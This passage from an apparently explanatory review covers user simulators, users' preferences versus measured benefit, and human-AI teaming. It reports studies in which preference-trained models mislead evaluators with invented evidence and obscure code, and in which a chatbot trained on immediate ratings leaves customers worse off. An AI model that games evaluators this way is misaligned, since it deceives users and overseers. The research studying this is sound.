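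This cooperation makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human customers and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones. With four models fine-tuned to act like users or humans, success fell below the rate with human customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the complicated role instructions, not to greater realism.

Language models also rated the agent more favourably than people did. On a three-option question about whether the agent felt human-like, GPT-5.1 averaged 1.11 points higher than people, or 55% of the scale. It also gave higher ratings on whether it would use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings on whether the task had succeeded.

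GPT-5.1 scored some things too generously and others too strictly, and LACIE's median cutoff can't correct that. The cutoff depends only on which replies score higher than others, so LACIE would be little affected if a listener scored every reply too generously by the same amount.

Prompting the simulator to be more realistic didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test of one prompt, and a different prompt might work better.

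### A rule for success and what customers thought

τ-bench also has a written rule for success. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues compared this reward with what the human customers said in a survey after 495 conversations.

Customers judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. They judged 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whichever reward the agent got.

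One reason the rule and the customers' judgements differ is that the rule gives different outcomes the same score. If company policy forbids a refund and the agent correctly refuses it, the database can end up as expected even though the customer gets nothing. But customers can be wrong too, because they don't see the database and might leave happy with the wrong booking. Some τ-bench tasks also have known errors. The result doesn't establish whether the rule or the customers' judgements are closer to user utility.

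LACIE's rule for correctness is easier to justify for trivia, but a designer extending the method to customer service would have to decide what counts as a correct answer before considering who accepts it.

### Assistants trained with different simulators

A simulator that behaves unlike people might still help train a good assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changing only the simulated user.

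All the simulators in the main comparison used the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B. The simplest was prompted to play a user with a given goal. A second version started each conversation with a real person's first message and role-played the rest. A third added a random personality, such as that of an impatient user. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on users' messages from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This version also started with a real first message.

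The assistant talked with its simulated user for up to five turns without being given the user's goal. Two language models, which were given the goal, then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to get higher scores. The judges, the scoring guide and the training method were the same each time.

Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for a good reply. Three different language models judged the replies. The researchers also had every assistant talk with all four simulators and with a new one fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations. The two judges from training scored these conversations, and the last two columns show some of their scores, rescaled to 100.

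| Simulated user in training | Wins over untrained assistant | Checklist items met | Score with simple role-play | Score with new fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Simple role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-play, real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-play, real first message and personalities | 61.3% | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
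| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

The four trained assistants look about equally good when tested with the simple role-play simulator, but with the new simulator, the one trained on role-play falls almost 10 points behind the one trained on human messages. Testing a model with the simulator used to train it can hide such differences, and LACIE's main results come from that kind of test.

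Using a larger model as the simulator helped only when the model had been fine-tuned on data from people. Replacing the model behind the best role-play simulator with Qwen3-32B raised the share of checklist items met from 57.7% to 59.2%, which is within the margin of error. With fine-tuned simulators, the share rose from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion.

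WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator, since both draw on WildChat. The test with people doesn't have this problem. Suh and colleagues asked 283 participants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two assistants. For at least five turns, each participant picked the better of two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
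|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play over untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned over untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned over simple role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the simple role-play simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points but made no detectable difference with people. This is strong evidence that the choice of simulated user can affect how the trained assistant performs, because the assistants differed only in the simulator used to train them.

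The human study didn't include the two better role-play simulators, so the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the best role-play may be smaller than the study measured. The study also measured which reply people preferred, not whether their writing improved. A 3-billion-parameter assistant has a lot of room to improve, so a much stronger one might gain less from any of these simulators.

Fine-tuned simulators had looked much worse in the customer-service study. UserLM-8B, which was also trained on WildChat users' messages, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. The simplest explanation is that the tasks differ. WildChat contains ordinary requests to a chatbot, while a τ-bench customer must follow detailed instructions about who they are and what they want. A simulator trained in one setting may not behave like people in another.

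### When is a simulated listener good enough?

A simulated listener doesn't need to behave realistically for every purpose. In LACIE, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained with a crude simulator, a prompted Mistral-7B, and human workers then accepted 47% fewer wrong answers. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* also reports that strategies learned with imperfect simulated users transferred to people.

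LACIE's task was probably easier than the writing assistants'. Its listener made one decision about each reply, so small errors couldn't build up over a conversation. Half of each outcome also came from an answer key and didn't depend on the listener. Similarly, Suh and colleagues found that on WildBench the choice of simulator made no significant difference to maths and coding, which tend to have correct answers. It made the most difference to creative writing, at 13 percentage points.

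LACIE also trained the model to make only a coarse distinction, sounding less sure when an answer is likely to be wrong. People disagree about how much doubt "I believe" conveys, but the examples from Tao and colleagues show little disagreement that "I'm positive" sounds surer than "it might have been". A simulated listener only has to get that contrast right. Errors of 13 points would be a serious problem if designers wanted the model to distinguish an 80% chance from a 95% chance, as the pharmacist needs.

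Simulated listeners are less reliable for estimating the size of an effect than its direction. LACIE training lowered recall by 21 percentage points with the simulated listener but by about 3 in the small human study. A designer who relied on the simulator alone might have rejected a model that people found usable. A more lenient simulator could lead a designer to accept a model that people find hard to use.

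Testing with a different simulated listener is an easy first check. If a gain disappears, it probably came from a quirk of the listener used in training. A little over half of LACIE's gain in AUROC remained after such a change, which is encouraging, but both listeners were prompted language models and could make the same mistakes. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that a listener fitted to human data makes a better test.

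Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The human results don't have to match every simulated number, but researchers should report whether the ranking of the systems and the main conclusions stay the same.

The smaller set must still be large enough to answer the question. Suppose people accept 84% of a model's right answers, as they did before LACIE training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level, the designers would need about 260 right answers from each model, even if every decision were independent, whereas the LACIE study had 37.

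Designers need data from real users before they choose the listener's cutoff. A median cutoff makes the listener reject half of the replies by construction, whoever the users are. Designers could instead base the cutoff on decisions that the intended users have made with something at stake, or fit the whole listener to those decisions.

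## Do users prefer the answers that help them most?

Designers who don't trust their own ordering could ask users to rank the answers. The designers would then no longer have to guess at *w*, *h* and *e*, because users can take their own stakes, skill and effort into account. But users usually compare answers before using them, so their ranking is partly a forecast. Training on that ranking serves users only if they can tell in advance which answer will help.

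### Planorama

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts using step-by-step plans for solving problems. Each plan listed what to work out at each step but gave none of the answers. Language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote two plans for each of 150 maths problems and 150 trivia questions.

The 126 participants used the plans in an interface called Planorama. They saw a question with both plans and picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The interface then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions (attempts to answer a question by following a plan).

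A plan counted as more helpful if people using it were right on the first try more often and took less time. Nobody could try both plans for a question, because after the first they would know the answer. One plan might therefore have gone to better problem-solvers by chance. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. In its standard form,

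$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the skill of person $j$ and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$. An item in this study is a question combined with one of its plans. The number $\gamma_i$ measures how sharply success on the item depends on skill, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose $\gamma_i$ is 1. Someone of average skill ($\theta = 0$) using an easy plan ($\beta = -1$) has a 73% chance of being right, and so does a skilled person ($\theta = 2$) using a hard plan ($\beta = 1$). The two plans would be equally helpful by raw accuracy. Item response theory can separate them because it also accounts for how well each person did on other questions. A similar formula covers the time people took when they were right. The more helpful of the two plans for a question is the one with the lower difficulty.

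The table shows how often different signals picked the plan that was more helpful to users, with ties counting as half.

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Preference of most users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's own results when following the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Preferences of six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Guessing would score 50% on average. With 150 questions in each subject, the users' scores have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so they are consistent with guessing and also with a modest ability to choose the more helpful plan. For 129 of the 300 questions, most users preferred the less helpful plan, so nearly half the preference pairs made from these votes would have favoured it.

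Some of the disagreement is probably measurement error, since each plan had only eight or nine executions on average. If people are right 80% of the time with one plan and 65% with the other, and eight people try each, the worse plan will come out ahead about one time in six and tie about as often. If errors like this made a quarter of the helpfulness labels wrong, users would actually be picking the better plan about 58% of the time instead of 54%. Some of the disagreement may also come from pairs of plans that were equally helpful.

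Another comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't require labelling either plan as better. The interface assigned plans at random, so Balepur and colleagues could compare attempts where users got the plan they had picked with those where they got the one they had rejected. Accuracy and speed were about the same. This is also evidence against the idea that each user picks the plan that works better for them and the votes look random only because different plans suit different people.

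### Why users picked the less helpful plan

Balepur and colleagues checked whether five simple features could predict which plans users preferred: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and readability. These features explained 12% of the variation in preferences for maths and 14% for trivia, but at most 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped. Users favoured shorter plans, which did help more in trivia. In trivia, they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question.

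The researchers also read all 129 cases where most users preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had flaws that only appeared in use. One question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. Users preferred a plan to look this up in a single search, but the search led one of them to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the answer right.

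In other cases, users seem to have preferred a familiar method. One maths problem asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game. Most users preferred the plan that worked out her points from three-pointers for the whole season and then divided. The other plan started with her 23 points per game and subtracted 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers, leaving 9 points, or 3 three-pointers. Everyone who used this plan got the right answer, compared with 30% of those who used the popular one.

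Both basketball plans are correct, so a rule that only checks correctness couldn't choose between them. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by users and GPT-4o using the least helpful plans, and found that most came from carrying out a correct step badly. For example, a user who had to count the letters in "Jessica" counted six instead of seven.

These results come from short tasks with a single right answer, and from plans that deliberately left the solving to the user. The plans, the GPT-4o judge and the reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models might be better at predicting what helps people. Users might also judge finished answers better than plans, at least on subjects they know well.

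### Programmers' choices and their speed

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the same mismatch in programming. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI help. The others had one of seven models, which either autocompleted their code or answered questions in a chat window.

The study inferred programmers' preferences from the share of autocomplete suggestions they accepted and the share of chat messages from which they copied code. Afterwards, participants also rated how helpful the model had been, from 1 to 10.

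| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b came last on every measure of preference, but its users finished tasks faster than users of the smaller CodeLlama-7b. In chat, they were 23% faster (95% interval 3% to 39%). Mozannar and colleagues found two likely reasons for its unpopularity. Over half of the comments on its autocomplete were complaints that it ignored the context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models, though the delay had no significant effect on how well people did.

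Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. That is a strong conclusion to draw when only one of the three models is out of order between the two rankings. GPT-3.5 was the most popular model, and programmers also worked fastest with it. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

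The study does show a problem with counting acceptances, and this problem also matters for LACIE's listener. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later, and found that more of it remained from CodeLlama-34b than from CodeLlama-7b. This result fits the time measurements better than the acceptance rates do.

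In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied a 19-day suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when most of its users switched to a model that scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua tracked the code changes that 297 developers submitted to projects on GitHub. The share of these changes that projects incorporated within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, which includes zero.

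This tests whether benchmark scores predict useful work, not what developers preferred. The outcome is also close to an acceptance rate, because in a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by the person who submitted them, usually without anyone else's approval. More than nine in ten of the Fable 5 users' changes already went through before the model's release, which left little room for improvement.

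People can misjudge whether AI helps them at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. The developers expected AI tools to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with the tools.

The size of that slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data and gives a 95% interval from 0.2% faster to 42% slower. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, but there were only nine of them and METR warns about how they were selected. The trial is therefore poor evidence about today's tools, but it is still a clear example of experts making wrong forecasts about work they knew well.

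### Mnemonics that students liked and mnemonics that worked

In an earlier study, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), Balepur and different colleagues compared which mnemonics students preferred with which helped them learn, then used both measures to train a model. The 45 students studied difficult English words with flashcards. When a student got a word wrong, the app showed a mnemonic written by a language model. A mnemonic for "benevolent" might link the word to "benefit" and describe a kind boss who gives employees benefits.

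The students rated each mnemonic from 1 to 5 when they saw it. After getting a word right, they also picked which of two mnemonics for it they thought would help them learn best. The app counted how many attempts each student needed to get the word right. Over three months, this produced 2,684 preference labels.

With ties excluded, ratings and direct comparisons favoured the same mnemonic 67.5% of the time. Ratings favoured the mnemonic that helped students learn more 50.7% of the time, and direct comparisons did so 40.7% of the time. The last figure comes from 59 pairs, too few to show that students chose worse than chance. Individual students' ratings of a mnemonic were also almost uncorrelated (−0.06) with the number of attempts they then needed.

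The researchers combined data on what users liked with data on how quickly they learned. They assumed that each mnemonic had a single hidden effectiveness score, and that a higher score made good ratings, wins in comparisons and quick learning all more likely. They estimated the scores that best fitted all three kinds of data. In each preference pair for DPO, the mnemonic with the higher score was the preferred one.

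Direct comparisons produced 348 usable training pairs, and the combined score added 129 for mnemonics that had tied or that students hadn't compared. GPT-4 judged the resulting model's mnemonics better for 28% of new words and worse for 18%, with ties on the rest. But the researchers had checked GPT-4 against students' direct comparisons, which hadn't matched how well the mnemonics helped them learn. The test therefore can't show whether students learned faster with the new mnemonics.

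### Ratings before and after the outcome

If users judge answers badly because they haven't yet seen what happens, designers could wait and ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried a cheaper version of this, which simulates the consequences and then asks for feedback. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

One of their examples is a shop's chatbot advising a customer who wants a television with an 8K screen. Let $EU(s)$ be the customer's expected utility if the true state of the world is $s$, which includes what each television can do. Asking for a rating straight after the conversation measures something close to the foresight value, whereas simulating the purchase measures a hindsight value:

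$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[EU(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s)\big]$$

Here $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation, and $P$ describes the world according to a simulator that doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot falsely says that a television is 8K, the foresight value goes up because $b$ changes. The lie doesn't change $P$, so training on hindsight ratings doesn't reward it.

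Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models both ways, using feedback from customers simulated by a larger Llama model. They scored a customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirement, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings made its simulated customers more satisfied, but their true utility fell below zero.

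They then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in an imaginary shop. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot a second time.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
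| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots equally well before they learned the outcome, so a developer comparing immediate ratings would have had no reason to avoid the one that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is stronger evidence than Planorama's that relying on preferences can hurt users, because it measures what happens after a model is trained on those preferences. However, the preferences used in training came from a simulated customer, and people took part only in the test.

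The utility formula is also a proxy written by designers. In the payoff model's terms, it sets *w* to 1 and *s* to 0, which treats a bad purchase as exactly as harmful as missing the best one. The bad purchase might be worse for a customer who can't return the television.

Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so those who had passed up a suitable television didn't find out. Users who reject a right answer wouldn't find out either, so feedback given after the outcome would tend to reveal mistakes only when users accept a wrong answer.

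### Training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing

In the shop, the chatbot could lie because customers couldn't see the products' features. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar effect when people had everything they needed to check an answer except time. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Wen and colleagues trained language models on two tasks. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained it twice, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and once with a reward model based on users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. In the programming task, they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs that passed two simple tests, which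 imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge answers the model gave before and after training. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for judging correctly. The false accept rate in the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

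| Training reward | Change in share of answers approved | False accepts before | False accepts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators spent at least as long on the answers written after training, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. On the reading task, the trained models backed wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the clearer program the model had written before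 training.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

This helps explain how a weak link between preference and benefit can lead to harm. Planorama's users chose between two existing plans, and their choices made little difference to how well they did. But training searches through far more possible answers and favours the ones people overrate, much as it did with the proxy rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

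LACIE training, which used an answer key to identify false accepts, had the opposite effect on the workers in its human study. People can't penalise a mistake they don't notice, so despite its faults, a written ordering with an answer key can protect users from errors they would have rewarded.

However, these experiments used small models, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The results show that ordinary preference training can have this effect, but not how often it does in current assistants, whose developers may combine human feedback with automatic tests and other checks.

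### What else can a preference express?

A defender of preferences could reply that people are entitled to care about more than results, such as whether an assistant is pleasant to use, writes in a style they like or doesn't make them work too hard. Balepur and colleagues accept this and warn that training only for measured success could have a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect. The mnemonic study gives another reason for caution, since a bizarre or offensive mnemonic might still help students learn.

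In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to continue with. 54.6% chose the flattering one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They wanted something other than usefulness from the conversation and weren't confusing the two, even though the title describes a harm that would come later, in their dealings with other people.

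This reply doesn't explain the Planorama result. Participants were asked which plan would help them answer more accurately and quickly, rather than which they liked, and their predictions were poor. The mnemonic study's direct comparisons also asked what would help students learn, and the students judged this poorly too.

The reply is much stronger as an argument about cases where results are equal. If people do about as well with a plan they like as with one they don't, giving them the one they like loses nothing. When results differ, the payoff model gives a rough estimate of the loss. Choosing an answer whose probability of being right is lower by $\delta$ reduces the average payoff by $\delta(1+w)$. In one Planorama question, users preferred a plan with 67% accuracy to one with 100%. With *w* at 1, the preferred plan's appeal would have to be worth about two thirds of a right answer to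 make up for its lower accuracy.

What people say they value in general can be a poor guide to what they choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting help with an email, but urgency didn't predict their choices. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 AI responses. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that others considered strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on measurable signs of it in the text.

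Preferences also depend on what people think they are choosing for. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants first chose between AI advisors after reading their advice, and later chose advisors for new tasks, some of which gave the AI more autonomy. In the later choices, they leaned more towards advisors whose decisions matched their values, and less towards those that only gave reasons they agreed with. The later choices also added an option to refuse AI help, which may explain some of this shift.

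The shop experiment suggests a fairer way to treat preferences: checking whether people keep them once they know the facts. Someone who knows that a friendly assistant is slightly less accurate and still prefers it has a good claim to it. The customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had no such informed preference, since their average rating dropped by more than a point once they learned what they had bought.

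## Is the user's own ranking the best target for a team?

A model trained on a user's ranking of its answers might not be the best partner, even if the user knows exactly what they want and ranks the answers without error. The team's result depends on what the person does with an answer, and people sometimes make better decisions after seeing an answer they would have ranked lower.

### Shortlists that leave out the second-best option

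*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that narrow many options down to a few, as a map app does with routes, and let a person pick from the shortlist. The person has a true ranking of the options but can't always recognise it, so they sometimes pick the wrong one.

In one example, Alice's true ranking of three routes is $x_1, x_2, x_3$, and only $x_1$ has any value to her. When she chooses alone, she picks $x_1$ 90% of the time and mistakes $x_2$ for the best route the other 10%. If an app ranks the routes as she does and shows her its top two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, she makes the same mistake just as often. If it shows her $x_1$ and $x_3$, which she never confuses, she always picks $x_1$.

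For a more general case, Song and colleagues use the Mallows model, in which a person whose true ranking is $\rho^*$ perceives the ranking $\rho$ with probability

$$P(\rho) = \frac{e^{-\phi\, d(\rho,\rho^*)}}{Z}$$

Here $d$ counts the pairs of options that $\rho$ puts in the wrong order, $\phi$ is the person's accuracy, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three options, only the best has value, $\phi$ is 1, and the algorithm shows its top two. The table gives the chance that the person ends up with the best option. (These figures apply the model to an invented case.)

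| Algorithm's ranking | Algorithm makes no errors | Algorithm is as error-prone as the person |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 67% | 67% |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ (the user's own) | 73% | 69% |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 84% | 74% |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 73% | 56% |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 0% | 25% |

The ranking $x_1, x_3, x_2$ beats the user's own because people confuse $x_1$ with $x_2$ more easily than with $x_3$. To put $x_3$ above $x_1$, the person must misorder at least two pairs. Song and colleagues prove that swapping two options of equally low value always helps in this way, while moving the most valuable option down the algorithm's ranking hurts.

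But the second-best option is often worth something. If $x_1$ is worth 1 in this example and $x_2$ is worth 0.8, an error-free algorithm with the user's own ranking gives the user an average of 0.95. Swapping $x_2$ and $x_3$ lowers this to 0.84, slightly less than the 0.86 the user would get with no algorithm. The swap helps only if $x_2$ is worth less than 42% of $x_1$. This limit is about 90% for someone who would find the best option alone 95% of the time, and under 4% for someone who would find it only 37% of the time.

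This is a problem for any method that starts from a ranking without knowing how much each answer is worth. The user's ordering is $x_1, x_2, x_3$ whether $x_2$ is worth 0.1 or 0.8, but the best shortlist differs between the two cases. A designer who has only the ordering can't tell whether departing from it would help.

The model also assumes that people consider only the shortlist and that the order of the options on the screen doesn't affect their choice. Song and colleagues say the second assumption is almost certainly false. They support their results with proofs and simulations, not experiments with people. The results apply more directly to assistants that offer several drafts or recommendations than to LACIE, whose listener sees one answer at a time.

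With many users, there may be no single ranking to follow. If 99% of users have one taste and 1% have the opposite, the ranking with the highest average utility follows the majority and can leave the rest worse off than they would be alone. Song and colleagues show that some randomness in the shortlist can help, because the majority will usually ignore an option that only the minority values. In one simulation, requiring every type of user to benefit lowered the highest achievable average utility from 0.989 to 0.954.

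### Inflated confidence

Designers can also change how sure the advice sounds. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave people questions with two possible answers. Participants responded on a sliding scale from certain of one answer to certain of the other, then saw advice marked on the same scale and could revise their responses. The advice was the average response of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI model. It was roughly calibrated, and participants knew it was right about 80% of the time.

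| Task | Right before advice | Right after advice | Responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art period of a painting | 63.7% | 75.5% | 52% |
| City in a photo | 70.7% | 77.1% | 56% |
| Sarcasm in a comment | 72.7% | 76.1% | 35% |
| A person's income level | 70.1% | 73.6% | 48% |

The advice helped on every task, but participants would have done better on average by simply copying it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the most accurate final answers. If $A$ is the log-odds of the original confidence, the advice shown is

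$$g(A) = \sigma\big(\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable and $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1, advice that is 60% likely to be right is shown as 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer never changes.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested new participants on all four tasks and found that showing more confidence than the advice deserved could improve people's final answers. This would plausibly help people who relied too little on good advice.

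The workers in the LACIE study had the opposite problem, accepting most of the untrained model's wrong replies. Making every reply sound more confident would probably have led them to accept even more. So how confident an answer should sound depends on whether its readers tend to trust the model too little or too much.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. Their participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was overconfident. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people did learn the results, and a few confident wrong answers reduced their later winnings.

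### What does calibration guarantee?

If deliberately miscalibrated advice can improve decisions, a team needs more than calibration. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, point out that a model is calibrated only relative to some way of grouping cases. Within each group, its confidence has to match how often it is right. The weakest version puts every case in one group. A model that gives 60% confidence for every trivia answer and is right 60% of the time passes this test, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to accept.

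Finer groups make the model's confidence more useful, but the user may know something the model doesn't. Suppose a model's answers are right 75% of the time when it says "75%", and a user has a vague hunch about each question. The answer is right 90% of the time when the hunch agrees with the model and 60% of the time when it disagrees, and the two cases are equally common. A user who needs at least a 70% chance of a right answer should reject the answers that contradict the hunch, but would accept every answer if they relied only on the stated 75%.

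Nalisnick and colleagues describe work on this problem by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, who recommend that the model's confidence also be calibrated at each level of the person's own confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a study by Cao and colleagues, which found that confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated.

Their own results mostly concern systems that automatically combine a person's prediction with a model's. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the combined prediction isn't calibrated for the groups of cases that the person can tell apart, because the system receives only the person's answer. If a doctor says "benign" with 60% confidence about one patient and 95% about another, the system gets the same word both times. In two simulations, the combined predictions had no calibration error across the groups the model could tell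 apart, but errors of 0.09 and 0.14 across the person's groups.

A better model can also make one common method of combining predictions worse. If the model has already used all the evidence in a picture, a person's opinion based on the same picture adds nothing new. The method still treats that opinion as independent evidence, so its combined predictions become overconfident.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with almost 29,000 image labels from 145 people. They varied the calibration of an image classifier and combined each version with the human labels. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions. But for images of skin lesions, the best-calibrated classifier did give the best combined predictions when the simulated human partner saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, because that information didn't overlap with the image.

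Some systems instead decide whether the person or the model should handle each case, which requires identifying where the person is more likely to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues show that such a system generally can't make the best choice when the person's advantage comes from information the system doesn't have, such as what a doctor has learned from years with a patient.

LACIE's simulated listener had no hunches of its own, so good calibration for that listener may not be enough for users who know something about the subject.

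### Agreeing with people and correcting them

In the trust formula that Amin and colleagues use, contradicting people when they feel sure makes them less likely to follow the AI system when they feel unsure.

In this example, a person feels sure in half of all cases and is right in 90% of those. In the other half, the person alone would be right 50% of the time, and the AI system is right 80% of the time. The table compares a system that is always right when the person feels sure with one that repeats the person's answer in those cases.

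| | Always right where the person is sure | Always agrees where the person is sure |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Chance that an unsure person follows it | 90% | 100% |
| Team accuracy when the person is sure | 90% | 90% |
| Team accuracy when the person is unsure | 77% | 80% |
| Team accuracy overall | 83.5% | 85% |

Under this formula, the agreeable system is the better teammate even though it is less accurate. But the formula assumes that people who feel sure never accept a correction, so correcting them can only do harm. If they accepted more than 30% of the corrections in this example, the accurate system would be the better teammate. People do seem open to correction. In the behaviour model fitted by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people who revised their answers moved furthest when confident advice contradicted them.

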